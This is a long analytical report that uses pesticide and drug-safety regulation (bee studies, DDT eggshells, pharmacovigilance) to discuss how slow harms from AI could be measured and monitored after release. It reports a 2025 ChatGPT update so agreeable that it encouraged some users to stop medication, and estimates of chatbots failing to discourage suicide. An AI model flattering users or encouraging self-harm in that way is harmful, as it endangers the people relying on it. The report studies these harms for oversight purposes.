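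The main objection to equivalence tests is that harmless products may fail them too. *Using equivalence tests in higher tier studies of honey bees* (2024) took 48 untreated colonies from a German field study and labelled half of them as treated. The ordinary tests correctly found no adverse effect. The equivalence tests could not rule out a high risk at every assessment, because the colonies varied so much. The paper suggests using the lower end of the control group's confidence interval as the baseline. Harmless products would then pass more easily, but noisier studies would have lower baselines, which would restore some of the incentive to run a poor study.

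In 2026 Poursina, Collison and Kimmel, whose paper lists the pesticide company Corteva as an affiliation, simulated tent studies under the new rules. To have an 80% chance of passing, a product with no effect needed seven replicates in the best case, and a product that truly reduced colonies by 9% needed up to 612. An older international guideline recommends a minimum of three. It should be hard for a product with a 9% effect to pass, because that is so close to the limit, so the seven replicates are a better measure of the burden on a harmless product.

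The arithmetic for AI is similar. A trial needs about 4,950 people per group to rule out a loss of 0.05 SD with a one-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power, if the true effect is zero. If the true loss is 0.04 SD, it needs about 124,000 per group.

### Who should choose the limit

These calculations depend on the size of effect that someone has decided matters. A company that chose its own limit could set it high enough to pass with a small trial, while a campaigner could set it so low that no affordable trial would pass. EFSA says that choosing the limit is outside its remit as a scientific adviser, so the Commission and the member states chose 10%. Bogen recommends the same separation for AI between assessing a risk and deciding how much of it to accept.

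Officials still need to know what a given loss would lead to, and for bees they largely didn't know. Schick and colleagues found no agreement on how large a decline in bees' performance would reduce pollination enough to matter. Published figures for a tolerable loss ranged from 7% to 20%.

Researchers studying AI mostly choose their own limits, such as the 0.25 SD in the comparison of AI and human tutors. For a harm that could affect a whole population, a public body would be better placed to set the limit, before the trial begins and using evidence of how a loss of that size affects people's lives. The limit should differ between skills, because a loss of 0.05 SD in children's reading probably matters more than the same loss in adults' mental arithmetic.

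### Trivial effects and false alarms

A developer with millions of users, by contrast, can detect differences that may be too small to matter. With a million people in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.004 standard deviations, or about 0.06 points on an IQ scale. Almost any change to a product might make a difference that size, so a statistically significant harm would be little evidence that anyone should act.

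Measuring many outcomes can cause false alarms, even in small studies. If researchers test 20 unrelated outcomes at the 5% level and the product affects none of them, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. They can avoid this by naming one main outcome in advance or by requiring stronger evidence for each outcome. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by 20, but this raises the sample needed to detect an effect of 0.05 SD from 6,270 to about 11,950 per group.

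A stated limit also helps filter out trivial effects. EU safety assessments compare a genetically modified crop with a similar unmodified plant and with a range of ordinary varieties. *Comparative safety assessment of genetically modified crops* reports that many measurements that differed significantly from those of the unmodified plant were still within the range of the ordinary varieties, so only a small share needed a closer look. A developer could likewise report whether the confidence interval for an effect is entirely below the agreed limit, entirely above it, or spans it.

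However, a larger sample does not correct an unfair comparison, such as one between chatbot users and non-users when lonely people are more likely to become users.

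## Baselines and causes

To find out whether chatbots make people lonelier, researchers need to know how lonely users were before they started, or how lonely similar people are without chatbots. A baseline is a record of how things stood before an exposure began. If nobody recorded one on purpose, someone may still have kept a usable record for an unrelated reason. A British biologist used such a record to discover how the insecticide DDT was affecting birds of prey.

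### Old eggshells and DDT

Farmers began using DDT widely after the Second World War. In the 1950s and 1960s peregrine falcons declined steeply across the northern continents, according to Peakall's *DDE-induced eggshell thinning* (1993), a personal account of the search for the cause. The biologist Derek Ratcliffe had visited British nests and noticed that eggs sometimes broke before they hatched. His *Decrease in Eggshell Weight in Certain Birds of Prey* (1967) reported 3 cases of broken eggs in 109 peregrine nests examined from 1904 to 1950, and 47 cases in 168 nests from 1951 to 1966.

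Later observers might simply have looked for broken eggs more carefully, so Ratcliffe also measured shells. He collected some himself and borrowed others from museums, as Patuxent Research Notes' *DDE and birds of prey* describes. Collectors had emptied each egg through a tiny hole, and he could not break the shells to measure their thickness. The birdwatching blog Outside My Window, in *How Museums Saved The Peregrine Falcon* (2017), gives the formula he used instead:

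thickness index = shell weight in milligrams / (length × breadth in millimetres)

For more than 125 years the average stayed at about 1.82. After 1947 it dropped 16%, to 1.53. At that average, an egg 50 millimetres long and 40 wide would have a shell weighing 3.06 grams instead of 3.64.

The old eggs made a good baseline because the collectors did not know they would be used to study shell thinning, so they could not have chosen eggs to suit an answer. If they kept only unbroken eggs, the collections would hide some of the thinning, since the thinnest shells break first. The timing of the thinning was also informative, because it began soon after DDT came into use and before the peregrines' numbers crashed.

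But farmers adopted other new chemicals in the same years, so the date alone could not identify the cause. Later studies found that the shells contained traces of DDE, which forms when an animal's body breaks down DDT. Within Britain, shells had thinned most where contamination with DDT and related chemicals was heaviest. In 1968 Hickey and Anderson reported that American peregrines were affected too. Researchers then fed DDE to captive kestrels and found that the more the birds ate, the thinner their eggshells became. The relation between DDE in the egg and thinning matched that in wild kestrels near Ithaca, New York, whose shells were about 10% thinner than before DDT. The experiment showed that DDE could cause the thinning, and the museum eggs showed when it began and how large it was.

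### The honey harvest in western France

The French beekeepers also had a record from before the exposure. Maxim and van der Sluijs reproduce an index of the sunflower honey that a sample of professional beekeepers in western France delivered to the cooperative France Miel. The average for 1988 to 1994 is 100.

| 1994 | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
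| 100 | 92 | 82 | 65 | 58 | 54 | 54 | 43 |

The decline began the year after farmers first sowed coated sunflower seed, which fits the beekeepers' suspicion. But there was no recovery in the three harvests after the 1999 suspension, so continued sowing of the seed cannot be the whole explanation.

Each of the other explanations involves a possible confounder, a factor linked to both the exposure and the outcome that can mimic or hide an effect.

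| Explanation | Why honey might stay low after the ban | Evidence that would separate it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Coated maize | It flowers with sunflowers and stayed legal until 2004 | Hives with and without coated maize within flying distance |
| Residues in soil | Untreated sunflowers absorb what an earlier crop left | Hives beside sunflowers on land with no recent coated crop |
| Régent TS | Farmers could sow seed coated with fipronil instead | Hives beside sunflowers with each coating, and residue tests |
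| Mites and disease | They weaken colonies whatever farmers sow | Mite counts, and honey yields where nobody sows coated seed |
| Changes in the sample | Beekeepers retire or keep fewer hives | Honey per hive from the same beekeepers every year |

Public scientists found an average of 10.25 ppb of imidacloprid in soil in the year of treatment and 4.4 ppb a year later. Untreated sunflowers grown the year after treated ones had 1 to 2 ppb in their flower heads. The suspension therefore reduced bees' exposure without ending it, so a slow recovery would not rule out Gaucho as a cause.

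Régent TS is harder to judge. France authorised it only in December 1995, so it cannot have caused the first drop, from 100 to 92. But the index had varied between 94 and 115 in the years before 1995, so that drop may have been little more than normal yearly variation. Most of the decline came after both products were in use.

In 2009 the French food safety agency reported that bee losses had several causes, and that disease was important in winter deaths. Maxim and van der Sluijs object that 43% of the documents the agency reviewed were about diseases and viruses and only 3% about imidacloprid. But the 2003 scientific committee, which mainly identified imidacloprid as a cause, had likewise read mostly about imidacloprid. Only five of the committee's 338 references appear in the agency's report.

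Disease and insecticide may also work together. In an experiment by Alaux and colleagues in 2009, bees that had the gut parasite Nosema and also ate imidacloprid died at a higher rate than bees with only one of the two. Infected bees need more energy, so they eat more and swallow more insecticide with their food. It is therefore a mistake to assume that the insecticide played no part whenever a death shows signs of disease. The Commission for Toxic Products made a related mistake when it said in 2002 that Gaucho could not be shown to be solely responsible for all colony losses in France. Nobody had claimed that it was; the beekeepers were asking whether it contributed to losses in areas full of coated sunflowers and maize.

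The index counts all the honey delivered, not the honey per hive, so it falls when a beekeeper cuts back for any reason. It ends in 2001 because too many beekeepers in the sample had retired, changed their business or left the cooperative. France banned coated maize three years later, when the record would have been most useful. The national beekeepers' union later said that the heavy summer deaths in intensively farmed areas had stopped. But France banned all farm uses of fipronil in the same year as coated maize, so even a perfect honey record could not have separated the effects of the two bans.

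### Comparing two changes

Ratcliffe compared eggs from before and after, and the France Miel index allows the same kind of comparison. A stronger design also follows a group that was never exposed and subtracts its change:

effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (unexposed after − unexposed before)

Suppose honey production fell from 100 to 43 where farmers sowed insecticide-coated seed, and from 100 to 80 in otherwise similar places where they did not. The estimated effect of the insecticide would be −57 − (−20), or −37 points, and the other 20 points of the decline would be due to whatever affected both places, such as mites or weather. This calculation assumes that production would have changed equally in both places without the insecticide. Researchers cannot observe that, but they can check whether production changed by similar amounts in both places in earlier years.

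Ecologists call this a before-after-control-impact design, and *Agrochemicals in the wild* (Mancini, Woodcock and Isaac, 2019) calls it the gold standard for monitoring pesticides. The paper also points out that nobody can collect the "before" data once a product is in use. It suggests instead combining wildlife records that volunteers have kept for decades with data on where farmers used each pesticide. One such study of 62 wild bee species in England found that populations disappeared faster where farmers used more neonicotinoids, and that the effect was three times stronger in species known to feed on the treated crop.

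The difference between species makes the result more convincing, because bad weather alone could explain it only by harming the crop-feeding bees three times as much as the others. The difference does not rule out every confounder, since bees that feed on oilseed rape may also depend more on farmland and so suffer more from other changes in farming.

### What can still serve as a baseline for AI

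Groups unexposed to AI are becoming scarce. Genre and Parpais report that two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees were using generative AI at the start of 2026. The remaining third probably differ in other ways, such as how much of their work involves a computer. Competitors that use AI may also affect them.

The nearest equivalents of the museum eggs are records made before late 2022 and kept for other reasons. One example is the biomedical abstracts that Kobak and colleagues searched for words such as "delves". Another is old exam scripts. An exam board that has kept them could give the same paper to today's students, without AI, and have the same examiners mark both sets without knowing the year. Health surveys that have included the same question about loneliness for decades also provide a baseline. The pandemic weakens all these records because it disrupted schooling and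 social life shortly before chatbots arrived, so a comparison between 2019 and 2026 would include the effects of both.

Researchers can still collect new baselines wherever an exposure hasn't begun. Schools can test children before giving them an AI tutor, and hospitals can record doctors' unaided performance before installing a tool. A developer can survey users before adding a feature such as long-term memory. These baselines can show the effects of the next change, but not those of the first years of chatbots. They also have to be collected before launch, so someone must think of the possible harm by then.

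### Gradual adoption, bans and outages

Researchers can treat an event as a natural experiment if it changes who uses a product for reasons unrelated to the outcome they are studying. The most common opportunity comes when institutions adopt a product at different times, and researchers can compare those that have it with those still waiting. This works best if the order is random, as it was for the veterans' hospitals that received the colonoscopy tool. Otherwise, the early adopters may already have been different from the others.

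Slow harms also make early adopters a poor comparison group for later ones. Suppose one school adopts an AI system in 2024 and another in 2026, and average scores on a test of unaided skill then fall by one point a year at each. In the second school's first year with AI, scores fall by one point at both schools, so comparing the changes shows no effect. Researchers have to compare each new adopter with schools that have not adopted AI, and there are fewer of those every year.

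Bans remove the exposure instead. In September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States announced bans on students' use of generative AI (Education Week, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*, 2026). New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students.

New York's ban covers eighth-graders but not ninth-graders, who are in high school, so researchers can compare the two grades within one city. If AI had been holding students back, eighth-graders' unaided skills should be stronger relative to ninth-graders' than they were in earlier years. New York State's yearly reading and mathematics tests stop at eighth grade, though, so researchers would have to give the ninth-graders a separate test. In Los Angeles, they would need to look for comparison students in another district.

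Neither city chose its policy at random. A district may ban AI because its teachers have already seen students' work get worse. If scores then return to normal, as they often do after an unusually bad year, the ban will appear to have worked. A worried district may restrict phones or bring back handwritten exams at the same time. Two districts are only two cases, however many students they have, just as six hives beside the same field count as one case.

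Students can also keep using chatbots at home. Suppose that their AI use lowers a skill by 0.05 SD, that the effect is proportional to use, and that the ban removes a fifth of that use. Scores would then rise by only 0.01 SD, and a study would need 25 times as many students to detect the change as it would if the ban ended all use. A study that finds no difference would therefore show that the ban did little, but not that AI does no harm. Researchers should measure how much students' total use falls before they interpret the scores.

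Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT in 2023 is better suited to studying cause, because the regulator imposed it over privacy and not over users' skills or wellbeing, but it lasted only about four weeks. Outages are even closer to random, since users don't choose when they happen, but most last only hours. Researchers can use them to measure how well people work when they suddenly lose the system, but not whether years of use have changed those people.

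### Young workers and the choice of comparison

The largest body of evidence on slow effects of AI concerns employment, and the findings depend heavily on what researchers choose as the comparison. As in Bogen's example of hiring software, they can see the effect only by comparing groups.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used US payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap, and firms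 had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more. The researchers say the gap may or may not be due to AI.

Changing the comparison changes the result:

| Comparison | Difference for young workers |
|---|---|
| Most and least exposed occupations, to June 2026 | −18 percentage points |
| The same, adjusted for sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| The same, adjusted for the share of graduates | −9 points |
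| Most and least exposed occupations in the payroll data, 2022 to 2024 | −13 points |
| The same in a large census survey, 2022 to 2024 | −2 points, with an interval that includes zero |

Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, and could have reduced hiring in the same occupations. Iscenko and Millet (2026) criticised an earlier version of the study and argued that AI was not the most plausible explanation. Adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates made almost no difference, and the gap kept widening after rates had peaked. But the measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effect on office jobs.

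Adjusting for education is harder to interpret. If the pandemic left recent graduates with weaker skills, education is a confounder and −9 points is the better estimate. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn at college, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect and −18 points is better. No statistical test on these data can show which estimate is better, because that depends on how the causes are connected. Adjusting for Nosema when studying imidacloprid would raise the same problem.

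Earlier trends also make causes harder to identify. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed in the first months of the pandemic, and has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall, which were complete by late 2022, could be a return to normal. AI could explain the other 17, but so could remote work and disrupted schooling.

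The gap between the payroll data and the census survey is the strongest reason not to apply the 19% figure to the whole country. The payroll sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services and differ most for education, health and public administration. Some young people may also have found jobs at small or new firms outside the sample.

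Two French studies make other comparisons. The Banque de France, in *Generative AI* (October 2026), found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but saw no discernible fall in total headcount. Both can be true because a firm that stops hiring keeps most of its existing staff for years. INSEE (2026), the French statistics office, found that employment in computer programming has begun to fall while the value the sector produces is rising, though a simple slump in demand would be expected to lower both.

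Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. A researcher who looked only at exposed jobs could have attributed the whole decline to AI. The Bank of Canada's *Les premiers signes d’un ajustement du marché du travail canadien à l’IA* also reports little evidence of a large effect, but some signs that some people have more trouble getting work in the most exposed occupations.

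Together, the studies make it likely that something has reduced the hiring of young people in exposed occupations in the United States and France, but they don't establish how much of the reduction is due to AI. Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't could help, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that this method has its own problems. Growing firms may be more likely to adopt AI, other firms may stop hiring before they adopt it, and workers whom one firm turns away may join its competitor, which would make the difference between the firms larger than the total loss of jobs.

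### Recovery after withdrawal

If a product causes harm, removing it should often reduce that harm. Italy suspended neonicotinoid-coated maize seed in 2008, after which reports of heavy bee deaths in spring fell from 185 that year to two in 2009, according to Maxim and van der Sluijs. Beekeepers' reports are a rough measure and two years is a short series, but the size and speed of the drop fit the suspected mechanism. Machines sowing the coated seed released dust that killed bees at once, and the suspension removed the source of that dust.

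Slower harms give less clear results. After the 2018 ban on neonicotinoids, researchers in France compared bird counts from 2013 to 2018 with counts from 2019 to 2022 at more than 1,900 sites. Numbers of insect-eating birds rose by 2 to 3%, according to Rare Bird Alert's *Birds Begin to Recover After French Neonicotinoid Ban*. Before the ban, these birds were 12% scarcer at treated sites than at untreated ones. Even if the ban caused the whole rise, and only treated sites gained, the rise would have closed only about a fifth of that gap. Good News Network's *Birds start to show signs of recovery after bee harming pesticide ban* misreports the 12% as an increase, but quotes the paper's title, which calls the recovery "weak".

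One possible reason is that exposure continued. *Human-Caused High Direct Mortality in Birds* describes a 2023 study that found five neonicotinoids in French farmland soil, including three that France had banned in 2018. The banned ones may have persisted in the soil, or farmers may have used them illegally. France also allowed imidacloprid on sugar beet again in 2021. Alternatively, insects, and then the birds that eat them, may need more than four years to recover. Or neonicotinoids may never have caused most of the 12%, because farmers who use them may also have fewer hedges or spray other chemicals.

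An English study gives some reason to take this last possibility seriously. *Using long-term datasets to assess the impacts of dietary exposure to neonicotinoids* examined 22 farmland bird species from 1994 to 2014. It linked neonicotinoid use to population change in 13 of them, but for nine of the 13, higher use went with better population trends. An insecticide is unlikely to have helped nine bird species, so it is more plausible that the places where farmers used it differed in other ways. The species' diets did not explain the pattern. The study tested whether birds were eating contaminated seeds and seedlings, so it is weaker evidence on whether they were running out of insects.

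With AI, researchers can randomly assign people to stop using it, as Zhao and colleagues did with the two-week break that reduced loneliness. A break with no effect would have been much harder to interpret, because some harms can remain after use stops. An adult who has stopped practising a skill may recover it within weeks, but a child who never learned to plan an essay will not be able to do so when a school blocks the chatbot. To test for that kind of harm, researchers would have to teach the skill after the withdrawal and compare how quickly those children learn it with how quickly children of the same age did before chatbots existed.

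## Ways of watching for harm after release

Researchers don't choose when bans and outages happen, and a baseline is useful only if someone keeps measuring afterwards. Drug regulators have done this for decades by collecting reports of side effects for as long as a medicine is on sale, and several proposals for monitoring pesticides and AI copy their methods.

### Drug side effects and the reporting ratio

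Before a medicine goes on sale, its maker tests it in three phases of trials, each with more patients than the last. Milner and Boyd (2017) explain in *Toward pesticidovigilance* that a fourth phase begins after approval and lasts for the product's lifetime. Reporting systems such as Britain's Yellow Card scheme collect reports of suspected side effects, and a global database, VigiBase, allows comparison across countries. This work is called pharmacovigilance.

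A regulator who has only reports doesn't know how many people had a side effect but didn't report it. Analysts therefore often compare products by the share of reports that mention a given problem. Suppose a regulator collected reports about chatbots. One chatbot has 2,000 reports, of which 60 mention emotional dependence. All the others together have 20,000, of which 200 mention it.

reporting ratio = (60 / 2,000) / (200 / 20,000) = 3% / 1% = 3

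The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.3 to 4.0, so chance is unlikely to explain the ratio. Drug-safety staff would call this a signal, meaning a reason to investigate. It does not show that the chatbot's users are three times as likely to become dependent. More of them may have been lonely to begin with, or a newspaper may have recently run a story about dependence on that chatbot. The ratio also depends on the number of unrelated complaints. If the company had fixed a billing fault that caused 1,000 of the 2,000 reports, the share would be 60 in 1,000 and the ratio would be 6, even though the number of dependent users had not changed.

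If every chatbot caused dependence equally, the others would have 600 reports of it among their 20,000, also 3%, and the ratio would fall to 1. The regulator would see no signal, although 660 people had reported the problem. This is a serious weakness when monitoring AI, because a harm from something all chatbots share would also affect the most people. To detect such a harm, the regulator would have to compare chatbots with another kind of product, or users with non-users.

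Individual reports work best for conditions that doctors can diagnose but rarely see. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. Doctors noticed individual cases, and researchers then used VAERS, the American system for reporting vaccine side effects, to find that the extra risk was mainly in younger men. A teenager whose essays get slightly worse because of an AI system has no symptom to report.

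### How few French beekeepers report their losses

France has a telephone service, OMAA, for beekeepers whose colonies are weak or dying. A specially trained vet takes the call and decides who should follow it up. In 2024 the service covered nine regions and received 838 reports, according to Plateforme ESA (2025), the animal-health surveillance group that analyses them. In the largest category of cases, 78% of visits took place within a week of the call.

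But only 550 beekeepers contacted the service themselves about problems seen that year. Plateforme ESA (2018) counted 54,584 beekeepers who had declared hives across France in 2017, so those who reported problems were about 1% of the national total. The share in the nine regions alone would be somewhat higher.

Beekeepers may report few problems even when many colonies die. *Analyse des déclarations de troubles de santé* (Alexandre, Barthelet and colleagues, 2023) describes a hard winter in Brittany, after which the service recorded 235 problems seen in March and April 2018. The region has about 4,000 beekeepers, so at most 6% reported a problem from those two months. The losses led to a national survey of winter deaths, which estimated that more than 30% of Breton colonies had died.

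The share of beekeepers who report to the service varies from year to year, so a rise in reports doesn't necessarily mean that things are getting worse. In 2019, reports from one area rose because professional beekeepers were applying for money to replace dead colonies and reported trouble in all their apiaries. The agriculture ministry's food directorate, DGAl, has acknowledged heavy under-reporting of bee deaths in an official surveillance scheme, with large differences between regions.

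Counts of this kind can also mislead about causes. The Académie d'agriculture's *Enquête DGAL 2015* sorts about 200 alerts from 2015. Investigators attributed 76 mainly to disease and 13 to certain or probable poisoning, and could not explain 36. Apiservices, a beekeeping website, reports that a group it calls an offshoot of the chemical company BASF then publicised the results when arguing about why French bees were dying. But about 200 alerts that beekeepers chose to make can't show what killed most French bees, particularly if some causes are easier to recognise than others.

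### Monitoring pesticides after approval

Milner and Boyd wrote their paper because they could find no equivalent of the fourth phase for pesticides. Boyd was then chief scientific adviser to the British environment department. Authorities checked residues in food, and some countries investigated reported incidents such as spills and dead animals, but nobody systematically tracked the environmental effects of normal use. In Britain, total neonicotinoid use across the landscape roughly quadrupled between 2000 and 2014, and no rule limited it.

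Milner and Boyd proposed a system called pesticidovigilance, in which manufacturers and growers would have to monitor how pesticides were used and what effects they had, following data collection plans registered in advance. Farm machinery that already records where it sprays could supply some of the data. They argued that farmers might benefit too, because regulators who knew more could be less cautious, and might even allow a banned chemical where a vital crop needed it. However, outsiders might not trust the results if manufacturers did the monitoring.

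*Postregistration Monitoring of Pesticides is Urgently Required to Protect Ecosystems* (Vijver, Hunting and colleagues, 2017) proposes that regulators recalculate the ratio of exposure to safe dose using concentrations measured in the field, and that a result above 1 automatically reopen the approval. Much of the data already exists. One pesticide atlas covers 550 substances in surface water at 700 places over 18 years. However, the EU's water monitoring leaves out the drainage ditches that pesticides reach first, and separate programmes count wildlife, often in ways that are hard to match with the chemical measurements.

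France's OMAA provides part of what these proposals call for. It started in two regions in August 2017, a month before Milner and Boyd's paper came out, and its *Bilan 2025* (2026) shows it expanding to national coverage in 2026. But it monitors sick bees rather than pesticides. The branch that deals with suspected poisoning takes only sudden mass deaths, which usually means at least a fifth of an apiary's colonies affected in under 15 days. In 2024 that branch received 56 of 798 cases. A colony that slowly lost its foragers over a summer would go to the general branch, where the most common findings are mites and viruses.

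Bayer (2017) complained that Europe had no permanent field monitoring that could show how bees had fared before and after the 2013 restrictions. Bayer opposed the restrictions, but the lack of data was just as much a problem for those who supported them.

Good monitoring is not enough if nobody has to act on the results. *Why Regulators Lost Track and Control of Pesticide Risks* (Benbrook, 2018) describes American maize and cotton genetically engineered to produce an insecticide. The Environmental Protection Agency required farmers to leave part of each field unprotected, so that insects without resistance would survive and breed, and it required funded monitoring for resistance. The plan worked so well that industry and growers pressed the agency to relax it. When monitoring later showed resistant insects spreading, the agency did not restore the rules. This case involved a loss of effectiveness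 rather than injury to wildlife, but regulators could fail to act on evidence of any slow harm in the same way.

### Seven ways to monitor AI

| Instrument | Good at detecting | Likely to miss | Speed | Cost | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reports | Unusual harms that people recognise | Harms that people don't notice or don't connect with AI | Days to months | Low | People choose what to disclose |
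| Incident databases | Dramatic cases in the news | Private and gradual harms | Weeks | Low | Mostly information already public |
| Analysis of public complaints | New kinds of complaint | People who don't post | Days | Low | Authors have not agreed to be studied |
| Repeated surveys of a fixed panel | Gradual change in the same people | Rare harms | Years | High | Consent, but sensitive records |
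| Sentinel sites | Small changes in skill or health | Outcomes nobody measures there | Months to years | High per site | Schools or clinics must share records |
| Company usage logs | Changes in what people ask and models answer | What happens after the conversation | Hours to days | Low for the company | Most intrusive |
| Long-running holdout groups | Harm caused by one feature | Harms shared with rival products | As long as the harm takes | Low to run, but some users lose a benefit | Little extra data if the outcome is already on record |

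The quick methods depend on someone noticing a problem or on signs of it in a conversation. The slow methods can find a loss that nobody has noticed, but someone has to decide beforehand what to measure.

### Adverse event reports and incident databases

In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues compare 11 American reporting systems for products and hazards such as drugs, aircraft and data breaches. They recommend requiring AI developers to report a short list of severe events and letting anyone report lesser ones. They argue that a broad reporting requirement would overwhelm regulators with trivial reports. They also recommend sending reports through existing agencies where possible, so that a fault in an AI medical device would go to the drug regulator.

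This is a sensible way to learn about severe failures, but slow harms would fall almost entirely under voluntary reporting, which works badly for French bees. People would be even less likely to report than beekeepers, who can at least see an empty hive.

Dai and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting, in which people affected by one particular system describe their experiences, and an administrator looks for patterns and has a planned response if one appears. They compare how two American systems use reports. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must reply, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action that resulted from analyzing the complaints together. VAERS is designed to find patterns and has often led to the discovery of vaccine side effects.

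Their proposal suits slow harms better than a list of severe events does, because a report could describe weeks of conversations and could come from a user's relative. A developer running the reporting system can check its own records and change the product immediately, but it can also ignore what it learns. An outside body has neither the records nor control of the product, so it has to rely on publicity or the law.

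Existing databases of AI incidents mostly collect news. According to *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the OECD's monitor lists more than 17,000 incidents and the AI Incident Database more than 1,600 reports. Journalists write about suicides and wrongful arrests, but rarely about someone who has gradually stopped calling their friends. A low count of slow harms in these databases is therefore almost no evidence that such harms are rare.

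### Complaints on social media

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT so agreeable that it encouraged some users to stop taking their medication. Users posted so many examples online that the company withdrew the update after about a week. Dai and colleagues point out that this problem was unusually easy to spot, because it affected almost everyone at once and made funny or shocking screenshots. People were also describing friends and relatives who had developed delusions over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. The press covered those accounts, but OpenAI at first took no comparable action.

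Rowe and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, tried to search for complaints systematically by using a language model to sort 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. They found 575,000 posts about harm from AI, which the model then grouped into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. Some subcategories, such as grief when a company withdraws or changes an AI companion, were missing from an established list drawn up by experts.

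The method is better at finding new kinds of harm than at counting them. Researchers checked 50 of the posts that the model had labelled as harm and found that only 70% of the labels were correct. At that rate, the full set would contain about 170,000 mistakes. Ordinary frustration with a product accounted for 45% of posts. Reddit users are also younger, more often male and more often American than people in general. One subcategory covers addiction, dependency and over-reliance, but none is specifically about losing a skill, perhaps because people seldom notice the loss.

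### Harm per exposure

More people use AI every year, so reports of harm would rise even if the systems were getting safer. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates harm and exposure separately, then divides harm by exposure. Its main example concerns Americans who talk to a chatbot about suicide or self-harm.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
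|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Those in which the chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

The total got worse while the rate improved. A developer needs the rate to judge whether a new safeguard works, and a health service needs the total to plan for people in distress. For comparison, the AI Incident Database contained only two matching cases for 2024.

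The estimates are rough. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and Mengesha and colleagues applied that share to every chatbot and to both years. They also took the rates of bad responses from OpenAI's figures for its own models. When they allowed for uncertainty, they found only a 59% probability that exposure had grown while the rate of harm fell. The figures also cover only what chatbots wrote and don't measure what happened to the people who read it.

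For a slow harm, the number of users is a poor measure of exposure. If harm builds up over years, the rate of harm per user will rise as the average user's history gets longer, even if the product doesn't change. Researchers would have to compare people who have used the product for the same length of time. Mengesha and colleagues accept that some harms are too diffuse or private for incident reports, and say those require surveys and company data.

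### Panels and sentinel sites

A survey also reaches people who have nothing to complain about, so it can estimate how common a problem is. Repeating it with the same people every year can show who changed and whether they had started using AI before the change. The main difficulties are cost and dropout. If the unhappiest people drop out, those who remain will look healthier than the population.

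Even a large panel can miss a diffuse harm, such as the earlier example of one extra case of depression per 1,000 users. A panel of 10,000 would measure the yearly rate of depression to within about 0.4 percentage points, four times the size of the effect. Panels are more useful for outcomes that everyone has to some degree, such as reading speed or hours spent with friends.

A sentinel site is a place where people take a few careful, regular measurements to learn about a wider area. For *A pan-European epidemiological study*, Jacques, Laurent and colleagues (2017) set up a standard monitoring network of 5,798 apiaries in 17 countries and tracked colony deaths for two years, so they could detect losses without waiting for beekeepers to report them. They linked colony survival to beekeepers' education and disease control. However, two years is a short time to watch for a harm that builds up.

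Schools could do the same for AI by giving each year's pupils the same unaided writing test, and hospitals could test their doctors in a similar way. Choosing sites at random would be best, because those that volunteer may be better run than most. Sites must also keep the test the same for years, which is hard when teachers want to improve it.

### Usage logs and holdout groups

A developer can see within hours that users have begun asking its model for something new. Anthropic's Clio system, which Dai and colleagues describe, groups conversations by similarity and has a model label each group, so it can find uses that nobody thought to look for. However, the logs don't record what happens outside the conversations. If a student stops asking for help with essays, the developer can't tell whether the student has learned to write them, given up, or switched to a rival chatbot.

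Logs also contain some of the most private things people write. In *Safe beyond sale*, Stein and Dunlop (2024) warn that government scanning of people's chats would limit political freedom. They suggest collecting more data from businesses that use AI in their operations and less from people using it privately. That would protect privacy but leave out much of the use that might cause loneliness or dependence. Asking users to donate their conversations is less intrusive, though people with something to hide are unlikely to volunteer.

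Of the seven methods, holdout groups are the best at establishing cause, because the company assigns people at random. They work well for a single feature, such as memory, but poorly for chatbots in general, since people without one chatbot can use another. Such switching dilutes the measured effect, as chatbot use at home would in a study of the school bans. If 60% of a holdout group used a rival chatbot just as much, detecting a true loss of 0.05 SD would take about 39,000 people per group instead of 6,270.

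A company also has a reason to end a holdout early, since people without a popular feature are getting a worse product. But a short holdout, like a ten-day bee test, can miss harms that take longer to appear.

### Linking the records

In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) argue that governments should connect three kinds of information. Companies that run the models know how much each industry and region uses them. Companies that build products on the models know what people use them for. Surveys, incident reports and official statistics show what happens to people and the economy. Each is of limited use alone. A rise in loneliness, for example, is hard to interpret without knowing where the use of AI companions has grown.

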